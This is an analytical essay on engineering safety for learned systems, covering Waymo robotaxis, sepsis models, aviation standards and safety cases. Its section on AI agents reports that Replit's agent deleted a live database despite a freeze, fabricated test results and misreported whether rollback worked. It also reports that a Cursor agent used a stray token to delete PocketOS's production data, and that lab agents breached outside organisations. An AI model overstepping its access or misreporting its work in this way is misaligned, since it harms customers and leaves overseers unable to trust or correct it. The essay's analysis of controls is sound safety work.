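American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have sometimes failed to do so. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about two dozen such cases, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. None of the Austin cases involved a collision. The evidence came from cameras on the buses.

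Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, but its robotaxis continued to pass school buses improperly. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations in Austin between the update and late January.

The NTSB, which had also investigated the Tempe crash, examined a 12 January incident in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had correctly stopped and requested confirmation, so better recognition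 of buses might not have prevented this violation. To prevent it, Waymo would have had to change what the assistant could see, how carefully assistants answered or whether the car accepted the answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents" came after the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it, since NHTSA may have counted incidents over a longer period after the update than before it, with more cars on the road. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents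 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. Comparing the rates requires knowing how often each group met stopped buses. Waymo's two dozen violations in about half a school year would be roughly 48 in a full one. Its rate would equal that of human drivers if its cars made up about 1 in 200 of the vehicles that met stopped buses (48 ÷ 10,000), and would be higher if they made up less. Waymo cites thousands of encounters a week nationwide but has not given the figure for Austin.

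### Crash rates and human drivers

For crashes, there is much better data on miles driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in a peer-reviewed journal. They compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars up to January 2025 with police-reported crash rates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but there were so few of these that the plausible range ran from 39 to 99 percent.

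Critics object that Waymo did the analysis and that the human figures include an adjustment for crashes nobody reported to the police. Even if that adjustment were too large and the true human rate were a third lower, the reduction for pedestrians would fall only from 92 percent to 88 percent. A stronger objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers. The reduction was still about 90 percent when the study compared Waymo only with drivers of recent models, though that group also included drunk drivers.

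Neither study says much about deaths, since even human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles.

There is still strong evidence that these cars crash and injure people less often than human drivers in the same places, and I don't expect the remaining objections to reverse that finding. The school bus violations are compatible with it, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds to the miles driven without a crash. The same decision could have killed a child who stepped out, but such events are too rare for the crash rate to reveal the danger in time.

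On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road near her school from behind a stopped vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and it estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14. The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A cautious driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have done so.

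### Failures that raise no alarm

The guidance unit on Ariane 5 raised an exception when it could not convert a number, and computers running CrowdStrike's sensor crashed when it read past the end of a list. The response to each error was disastrous, but it was clear that something had failed. The sepsis model gave no such sign when it scored a patient who was developing sepsis at 4. Its code ran as intended, and 4 is an ordinary score. The software could not have flagged the score as wrong without detecting the patient's sepsis, which is what the hospital installed it to do.

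An incorrect score may not be discovered until hours later, when the patient deteriorates and someone connects the deterioration with the score. Other errors may be discovered only because someone else was watching. Without cameras on the buses, most of Waymo's violations in Austin would have gone unnoticed.

A model can look more accurate than it is when records omit cases that it missed. Wong and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis. The model flags 60, whom doctors then treat. The doctors recognise another 20 without its help and miss the last 20. The records show only 80 cases, and the 20 patients whom both the model and the doctors missed count as correct predictions. The model's sensitivity therefore appears to be 75 percent (60 of 80) when it is really 60 percent (60 of 100).

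Some ordinary software also fails without any visible sign of error. Horizon's false shortfalls looked like real ones, and the Omnipod app displayed a dose of 2 units no differently from a dose of 0.2. Once either fault was known, though, an engineer could write a check for it. For Horizon, the check could compare the two branches' records of a cash transfer. Engineers have no corresponding check to show that a learned system's risk score of 4 is too low.

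Hospitals can track the share of patients who trigger an alert, along with other measures that don't require knowing whether the model's predictions were correct. Such monitoring would have revealed the change at the start of the pandemic within a week or two. It would miss a model that raises the usual number of alerts but for the wrong patients, and it would not have flagged the model that predicted costs.

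Checking a model's predictions against doctors' diagnoses is slow, even when the diagnoses are reliable. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 33 of whom develop sepsis, and the model's sensitivity falls from 60 to 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical significance, the hospital would need about 190 sepsis cases, which would take nearly six months to collect. By then the model would have missed about 19 more cases than it would have at its earlier sensitivity.

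## Incident reports on AI agents that change live systems

Epic's sepsis model could only raise an alert, and a nurse or doctor decided how to respond. With an AI agent, software carries out the model's output directly. The software gives a language model a task and a set of tools, such as a command line and a code editor. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* lists searching files, using login keys and contacting outside services among the things an agent can do.

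A wrong command from an agent is therefore both a mistake in learned behaviour and a faulty deployment. The model can misjudge a situation, as the sepsis model did, and its mistake immediately changes a running system. The damage depends largely on what access people have given the agent. The customers and companies involved often disagree about whether to blame the model or the access.

### Replit and the code freeze

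In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit, which runs a website for writing and hosting software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent reportedly deleted his production (live) database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and fabricated test results.

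The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes, but it could also reach the production database. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, with no approval step to enforce it. The agent's replies to Lemkin ruled out a rollback, but he later found that the rollback did work, according to posts that LatestLY reproduced. A customer who trusted those replies might have given up on recoverable data.

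Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the agent had deleted the data and wrote that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code. Separating the databases was probably the most important change, because it protects the data even if the agent fails to follow its instructions.

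### Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard. The Financial Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that those engineers did not need a second person's approval.

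Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the interruption as brief and limited to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It denied that a second outage had affected AWS. Amazon did not explain in its statement how engineers restored the service or whether they could have rolled back the change. Afterwards, AWS began requiring peer review for access to production systems.

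The two accounts of the December event are compatible on most of the facts and differ mainly over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But few engineers would choose to, and excessive permissions are more dangerous in a tool that sometimes uses deletion as a repair. Peer review is a sensible remedy on either account, and it is stronger than Kiro's default request for authorisation. That request goes to the person who set the task, who may approve it out of habit after many harmless ones.

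Outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026 led to a similar dispute. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that none of the outages it reviewed involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is correct, tighter permissions for the tool would not have prevented that outage, because a person made the change.

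### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented case from 2026 is the deletion of a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published a long account the next day. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own version in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April it did the following:

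1. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a login credential that did not match.
2. It found a token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. The token also gave access to everything else in PocketOS's account, including production data.
4. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the mismatch. Railway's programming interface required no confirmation.
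5. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane went more than 30 hours without learning whether the data could be recovered. Railway, which keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters, later recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

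Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's volume lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletions through this interface were permanent, as the documentation stated. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applied to the older interface too.

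Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens he described work only in a particular place, such as one project or environment, but don't limit which operations are allowed there. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but a production token created for managing web addresses might still have allowed it. Crane's request for limits by type of operation therefore seems justified.

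Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the safety rules it had violated. He presented this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The model wrote the explanation afterwards, in answer to a question that implied wrongdoing, and a language model can produce a plausible account of its earlier output whether or not the account is accurate. Replit's agent was wrong about a much simpler question, whether a rollback would work. The record of the commands an agent ran is better evidence.

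### Written instructions and enforced permissions

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A model receives its instructions as text, along with the task, the code and any error messages. Training makes the model likely to follow the instructions but does not guarantee it. Railway's server enforces permissions by checking the token before it carries out a request, and the result of that check does not depend on what the model has written. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also concluded that rules in prompts are not enforceable controls.

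Even rare rule violations add up. If a company's agents break a rule once in every 10,000 actions and take 20,000 actions a day, they will break it about twice a day.

Written rules can also fail to cover a harmful action. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted back to Crane prohibited destructive "git" commands, which act on the stored history of a program's code. A programmer would have understood the rule's purpose, but its wording did not cover the agent's deletion of a storage volume, which is not a git command.

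Several older engineering practices could have prevented or limited the damage without adaptation, regardless of why the model produced a bad command. *Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A token that could change only web addresses would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Separate test and production environments would have protected Lemkin's database. Backups help if the same command cannot delete both the data and the copies.

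They do depend on people setting them up correctly, as the AWS case shows. Restricting the PocketOS agent's own account would not have been enough, because the agent got its access from a file that happened to be on the same machine. Engineers have to consider every credential the agent can read. This is tedious, but they can list the credentials and test what each one allows, which they cannot do for everything a model might write.

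AI laboratories also failed to isolate their agents in 2026, and agents from several laboratories reached outside organisations. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. In August, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during another test. The agents' behaviour was part of the failure, since a test does not justify attacking a real company. But the laboratories were testing for dangerous abilities, so they had particular reason to make sure the agents could not reach anyone else.

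### More code than people can read

Agents also change live systems more slowly, by writing code that engineers later release. Reviewers are supposed to catch the mistakes. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts their *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the main program.

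| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5 times when they compared developers with coworkers in the same month. The company was also an unusually favourable place to look for a gain.

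The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If the median is a fair guide, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines. The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 percent to 21 percent, though the total they commented on still rose because there were so many more pull requests. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

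Despite this, the share of pull requests that engineers merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. This is reasonable evidence that the company did not have a surge of obviously broken code, since engineers would have reverted more changes if it had.

It is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because engineers often repair a defect with a new change rather than a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests, measured by the same method, grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones. They found that in the 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The defect behind Microsoft's email outage went unnoticed for more than three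 months, so a 14-day window would have missed it.

The revert rate can also stay flat while defects rise, if engineers notice a smaller share of them. Suppose 2 percent of changes are faulty and engineers revert half of those, for a revert rate of 1 percent. Later, 4 percent are faulty, but fewer people read the code and engineers revert only a quarter of the faulty changes. The revert rate is still 1 percent, but faulty changes left in service have risen from 1 to 3 percent of all changes. With 3.1 times as many changes, about nine times as many faulty ones would remain in service. He and colleagues have no evidence that this happened, and they acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and incidents.

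Research on the code itself is mixed. He and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Popescu and colleagues in which code written by agents needed more changes afterwards. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which later developers had no more difficulty working with code written with AI. Neither result measures the number of defects. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code. Even if accurate, that figure does not show that AI code fails more often than code written by people, which has also caused outages at nearly every large organisation.

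Evidence on review from other organisations is mixed too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8 points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. Rates were lowest, below 30 percent, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Even in early 2024, before such tools were in use, colleagues reviewed only about half of this group's work.

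In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the median project merged almost nothing without review. These results are compatible because a few large projects can dominate a total without affecting the median. Where projects did skip reviews, they seemed to choose by risk, merging 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. That priority is sensible, though a faulty test can let later defects through.

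Review also teaches engineers how their system works, and a reviewer who approves without reading learns little. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* describes the worry that eventually no engineer will understand a system well enough to repair it in a crisis. The UK's flight plan failure shows how much harm that can do, since staff needed the manufacturer to find the cause. But nobody has yet traced a major outage to this problem in AI-written code. Social media users blamed rogue AI for the outages of November 2026, but Entrepreneur reported that it was not the cause.

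Staged rollout works for AI-written code as it does for other code, and it matters more when fewer people have read the code. It can't help with a single command that deletes a database, because the deletion can't be tried on a small group first. A delay like Railway's 48 hours is the nearest equivalent, provided somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, well within that window.

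## What engineering standards ask for and what learned components can supply

Unlike PocketOS, which could give an agent access to its live database without asking anyone, an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before its flight software carries a passenger. It usually does so by following the standard DO-178C. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one to 2011. The standard is formally voluntary, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. A manufacturer that chooses it has to follow it in full.

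DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. As Pai points out, its drafters deliberately left failure probabilities out and relied on careful development instead. The worse the possible consequences, the more objectives a developer has to meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Required coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition shown to affect the result |
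| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement run |
| D | Inconvenience or slightly more work | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Someone other than the author has to do the checking for 30 objectives at Level A and two at Level D.

### One requirement through DO-178C

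Pai describes a system that watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they approach one. A hypothetical requirement for this system is to sound an alert when it has confirmed a sign ahead and the aircraft is either moving faster than 5 knots or has lost its speed reading.

Engineers first work out what would happen if the alert failed, which determines the level. They then break the requirement down into detailed ones, write the code, and link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction to find requirements without tests and lines of code without requirements.

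The tests come from the requirement. Four are enough for Level A, although three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations:

| Test | Sign confirmed | Faster than 5 knots | Speed reading lost | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Alert |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No alert |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No alert |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Alert |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, which would satisfy Level C. Tests 1 and 2 take the decision both ways, as Level B requires. Level A needs all four tests, because they must show that each condition can change the result while the others stay the same. If the programmer had reversed the check for a lost speed reading, the code would still pass tests 1 and 2 but would fail tests 3 and 4.

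Coverage also exposes code that doesn't trace to any requirement. If the tests never run a block of code, the tests may be incomplete, or the block may no longer be needed. Developers must remove code that serves no purpose. They can keep code they have deliberately switched off, such as code used only on another model of aircraft, but they must show that nothing can switch it on by accident. Under these rules, Knight Capital would have had to delete Power Peg or lock it years before a reused flag switched it on.

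Data files that change what a program does get similar treatment. Engineers have to verify the file together with the program, or test the program over the whole range of contents the file is permitted to have. Under that rule, CrowdStrike could not have released a file of patterns with fewer checks on the grounds that it was "data".

The FAA's rules for reused software are less reassuring. If the software needs no changes, the original approval can stand as long as its record in earlier installations is satisfactory and its original software level was high enough. Ariane 4's guidance software had a good record and flew on Ariane 5 almost unchanged, so it would probably have passed both checks, and only a safety assessment of the new vehicle could have stopped it.

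### The same steps on a neural network

The alert rule depends on a neural network that finds the sign in camera images. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through the standard's objectives to see which ones such a network could meet. Much of the standard carries over, but some of the central steps don't:

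| Step | Written alert rule | Network that finds the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Set the level | From the effect of a failure | The same |
| State the requirement | Exact conditions | "Find the sign", with a permitted miss rate |
| Trace the design to it | Each condition has its own code | No parameter stands for "No Entry" |
| Test against it | Four cases with known answers | Possible, but only for a sample of images |
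| Measure code coverage | Reveals untested code | A single image can run all of it |
| Find unwanted functions | Code without a requirement | No separate code to find or remove |
| Control versions | Code and settings | The same, plus large sets of images |

If the network's parameters were classed as a data file, engineers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is practical for a short table of settings but not for a large network. Dmitriev and colleagues instead treat the trained network as a detailed design from which a programmer writes the code. Level D has no objectives for detailed designs, so the network can meet every objective that applies.

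That is a fair reading of the standard, but it works because Level D requires so little, and it doesn't show that anyone understands the network better. The risk in Pai's example is tolerable only because a pilot is already supposed to be watching for the signs.

The network also needs something that DO-178C never asks of ordinary code, which is a number for how often it may be wrong. Pai derives one from the safety assessment, which allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images while there is still time to stop, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses 10 percent of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of that is:

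P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12 ≈ 0.00005

This is a quarter of the permitted rate, and the system would stay within that rate even if the network missed up to 12.4 percent of images. A learned component that is wrong one time in ten can therefore be good enough. Pai calculates that engineers would need about 26,400 independent, representative images to measure the miss rate closely enough, which is a manageable number.

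Pai defends the assumption of independence, but the system could miss far more signs if that assumption is wrong. The 12 images show the same sign in the same weather within a few seconds. Suppose fog hides the sign in all 12 images on 1 percent of approaches, and the network misses 9 percent of images the rest of the time. The network still meets its requirement, because it misses just under 10 percent of images overall. But the system misses at least 1 percent of signs, 50 times the permitted rate. The pilot, who is the main protection, probably can't see the sign in that fog either.

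### Two networks that have to agree

Level C does have objectives for detailed design. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, tried to meet them for a sign detector that could warn pilots or brake automatically. They used two networks with different structures. Different people built them with different programming tools and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program compared their results and blocked the output unless both networks detected the same sign in roughly the same place.

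They analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds or that the network affects. They met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the final code. They justified the other five, which include tracing the design and measuring coverage, by citing the two networks and the comparison.

Both networks are still untraceable. In place of the missing evidence, the design relies on the argument that two dissimilar networks will rarely make the same mistake, but the paper does not measure how often they do. Both could miss the same sign in fog, for example. The comparison threshold was also chosen to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, not derived from a tolerable rate of wrong answers. The design is a good way to catch mistakes that only one network makes, but I would want to know how often both are wrong together before letting it brake an aircraft.

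### A monitor that does not need the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, are cautious about such pairs because the gain in safety is hard to quantify or demonstrate. For components that nobody can verify, they recommend a *guard*, a simpler program that checks the component's behaviour and can override it. Engineers then gather their strongest evidence about the guard.

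A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed model of the core. In the taxiing example, a guard could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of restricted areas and sound the alert near any of them, whatever the network reported. Engineers could take this guard through every step of DO-178C. It would fail if the airport had closed a taxiway that morning and the map did not show the closure, which is when a network that reads the sign would be most useful.

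When the question is whether a camera image contains a person, checking the answer is as hard as producing it, so no such shortcut exists. A guard can still check something easier, such as whether radar detects a solid object in the way. But it will sometimes brake for harmless objects, and engineers may be tempted to weaken or delay it, as Uber did with its own emergency braking.

### Limits on where the system may operate

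Another response is to define an *operating domain*, the conditions in which a system may be used, and keep the system from running outside them. The data requirements for the runway sign detector list dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, but not night. A clock and a table of sunset times could enforce that limit.

Fog is harder because somebody has to decide when it is thicker than anything in the training images, and that decision may need another learned component. The National Academies committee warned that such a detector makes its own errors. It also recommended giving each learned component a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, but explained that these detectors are unreliable because a network tends to learn only the features it needs for its task. If colour never helped to tell one sign from another during training, the network may ignore colour and treat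 a sign of a new colour as familiar.

Engineers can test a novelty detector by withholding some kinds of objects from training and checking whether it flags them. The result is informative only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive after deployment, and the committee acknowledged that nobody can check this beforehand.

### Training data as the specification

The committee considers the training examples to be a learned component's specification, not just one piece of evidence about it. That specification is incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The committee therefore recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios, stating how much data and what variety each one needs, and setting stricter error limits where a mistake would do more harm. Ordinary training, by contrast, reduces errors in common situations by allowing more in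 rare ones. The committee also recommends that a separate team collect the test data.

Dmitriev and colleagues show what the paperwork for this could look like. They tagged each image with the written requirements it helped to satisfy, then counted the images for each requirement. Their published table covers 552 images, of which 228 are tagged for fair weather, 96 for fog and 48 for snow. All the weather tags together add up to only 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag. A table like this is useful because it makes such gaps easy to see.

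It can't reveal that a requirement is wrong. The images had to show signs from 10 to 16 metres away. At the taxiing speed and braking rate in Pai's example, an aircraft needs about 20 metres to stop, even if it starts braking at once. The two systems are different and aircraft often taxi more slowly, but a data set can meet all its requirements and still contain no image taken from far enough away for an aircraft to stop in time.

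### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is a natural way to combine guards, operating limits and test results, none of which is sufficient alone. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case.

For the dose classifier, one claim in the case might be that the pump never exceeds a drug's hard maximum, supported by tests of the written limit. Another might be that nurses receive a warning for at least 90 percent of smaller mistakes, supported by a trial with deliberately inserted errors. The inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so a good case would include that doubt and a response to it.

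The usual criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. Leveson made this objection in 2011 and preferred analyses that look for ways a system could be dangerous. The most damaging example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The company had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

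That conclusion supports both sides. People took false comfort from the document, but the method would have worked if they had applied it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter "risk cases" rather than abandoning the method.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers. They propose recording doubts, which they call *defeaters*, in the case itself. Whoever writes the case must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers should also ask whether a piece of evidence fits the opposite claim equally well. For example, two networks that agree could both be right, or they could both be making the same mistake.

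This would help if somebody has a reason to raise awkward doubts. A company that writes its own case can still fill it with doubts that are easy to refute. Bloomfield and Rushby do not report a trial comparing cases with and without defeaters. Researchers could run one by hiding known flaws in several safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Where the new standards stand

Three efforts to write rules for learned components have reached different stages.

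For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends the existing vehicle safety standards to learned components, with guidance on data sets, testing and the safety argument. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years and must replace or withdraw within six. In 2026 it is a common reference for carmakers, but they should expect it to change.

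EASA issued guidance in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them in aviation. It published a formal proposal in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. An international industry group has been writing a certification standard since 2019. Dmitriev and colleagues compared DO-178C with an earlier edition of EASA's guidance and found that the guidance had no counterpart to several DO-178C objectives, including tracing a network's design and measuring how thoroughly tests cover it. Leaving these objectives out may be realistic, because nobody knows how to meet them, but the missing confidence then has to come from something else.

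US law has allowed *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices since December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The dose classifier's maker might get permission to retrain it every three months, provided that each version does at least as well on fixed sets of orders for adults, children and patients with failing kidneys.

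This suits learned components better than a one-time approval because the model will change. But the agreed tests cover only what the manufacturer thought to check, so the FDA should be strictest about the choice of test groups.

### Is AI too new for these methods?

Bloomfield and Rushby start with two questions: what the system is, and how good it has to be. On the first, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software alone, because the harm depends on what the software controls. The answer to the second determines which methods are adequate. They argue that developers cannot reach the reliability a critical system needs by trying harder with everyday techniques. They considered the safety plans of AI companies in 2024 inadequate by this measure, since the plans relied mainly on trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the same model.

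Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, put more weight on organisations. They argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" once the assessment includes the people, incentives and procedures around the model. They say the knowledge needed to prevent a disaster often exists beforehand. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in technology companies, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news. They recommend senior safety staff with real authority and rewards for people who raise problems.

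Their examples are limited to disasters, so they leave out the many organisations that rush and dislike bad news but have not had one. Still, Uber's failure to use its recordings of its drivers and AECL's confident denials are hard to explain without considering the organisations, and no improvement to a model would have corrected either.

Other researchers think general-purpose models break an assumption these methods share, which is that a hazard analysis can start from a stated use. In 2021, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" and described such models as unfinished, with no particular task until somebody adapts them. The same model might summarise novels and propose drug doses, and its developer cannot list the hazards of every use.

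Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, the first five of which need a known application: describing the environment, stating what the system must do, finding hazards, setting safety requirements and checking that these cover the hazards. They suggest that developers work through a range of representative uses in detail. Learning from data causes a separate difficulty in the next two steps, specifying how the system works and verifying it. A chatbot has both problems, while a small network that reads runway signs has only the one caused by learning from data.

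Kroll and colleagues reply that calling a foundation model one component hides many components, inputs and human choices. Their reply works well for a hospital that uses a general model to check drug orders. The hospital knows its patients, can list the ways a wrong dose could get through, and can enforce a hard dose limit after the model's check. Most of the older methods then apply, however general the model is.

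A healthy organisation is a weaker answer when a company releases a model to the public or lets it act as an agent with broad access. Kroll and colleagues decline to discuss risk "from AI" apart from specific systems, so they leave out the case that most worries their opponents. Such a company can still investigate its near misses and protect staff who object to a launch, but these practices do not produce the missing list of uses. The most practical remedy may be to restrict what the model can access until someone has written that list.

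### Do standards reduce accidents?

Aviation provides the best evidence that engineering standards work. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the failures to earlier steps, such as the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, which did not deal properly with a single faulty sensor. The verification behind this record consists mostly of slow, expensive reviews and tests, with little mathematical proof.

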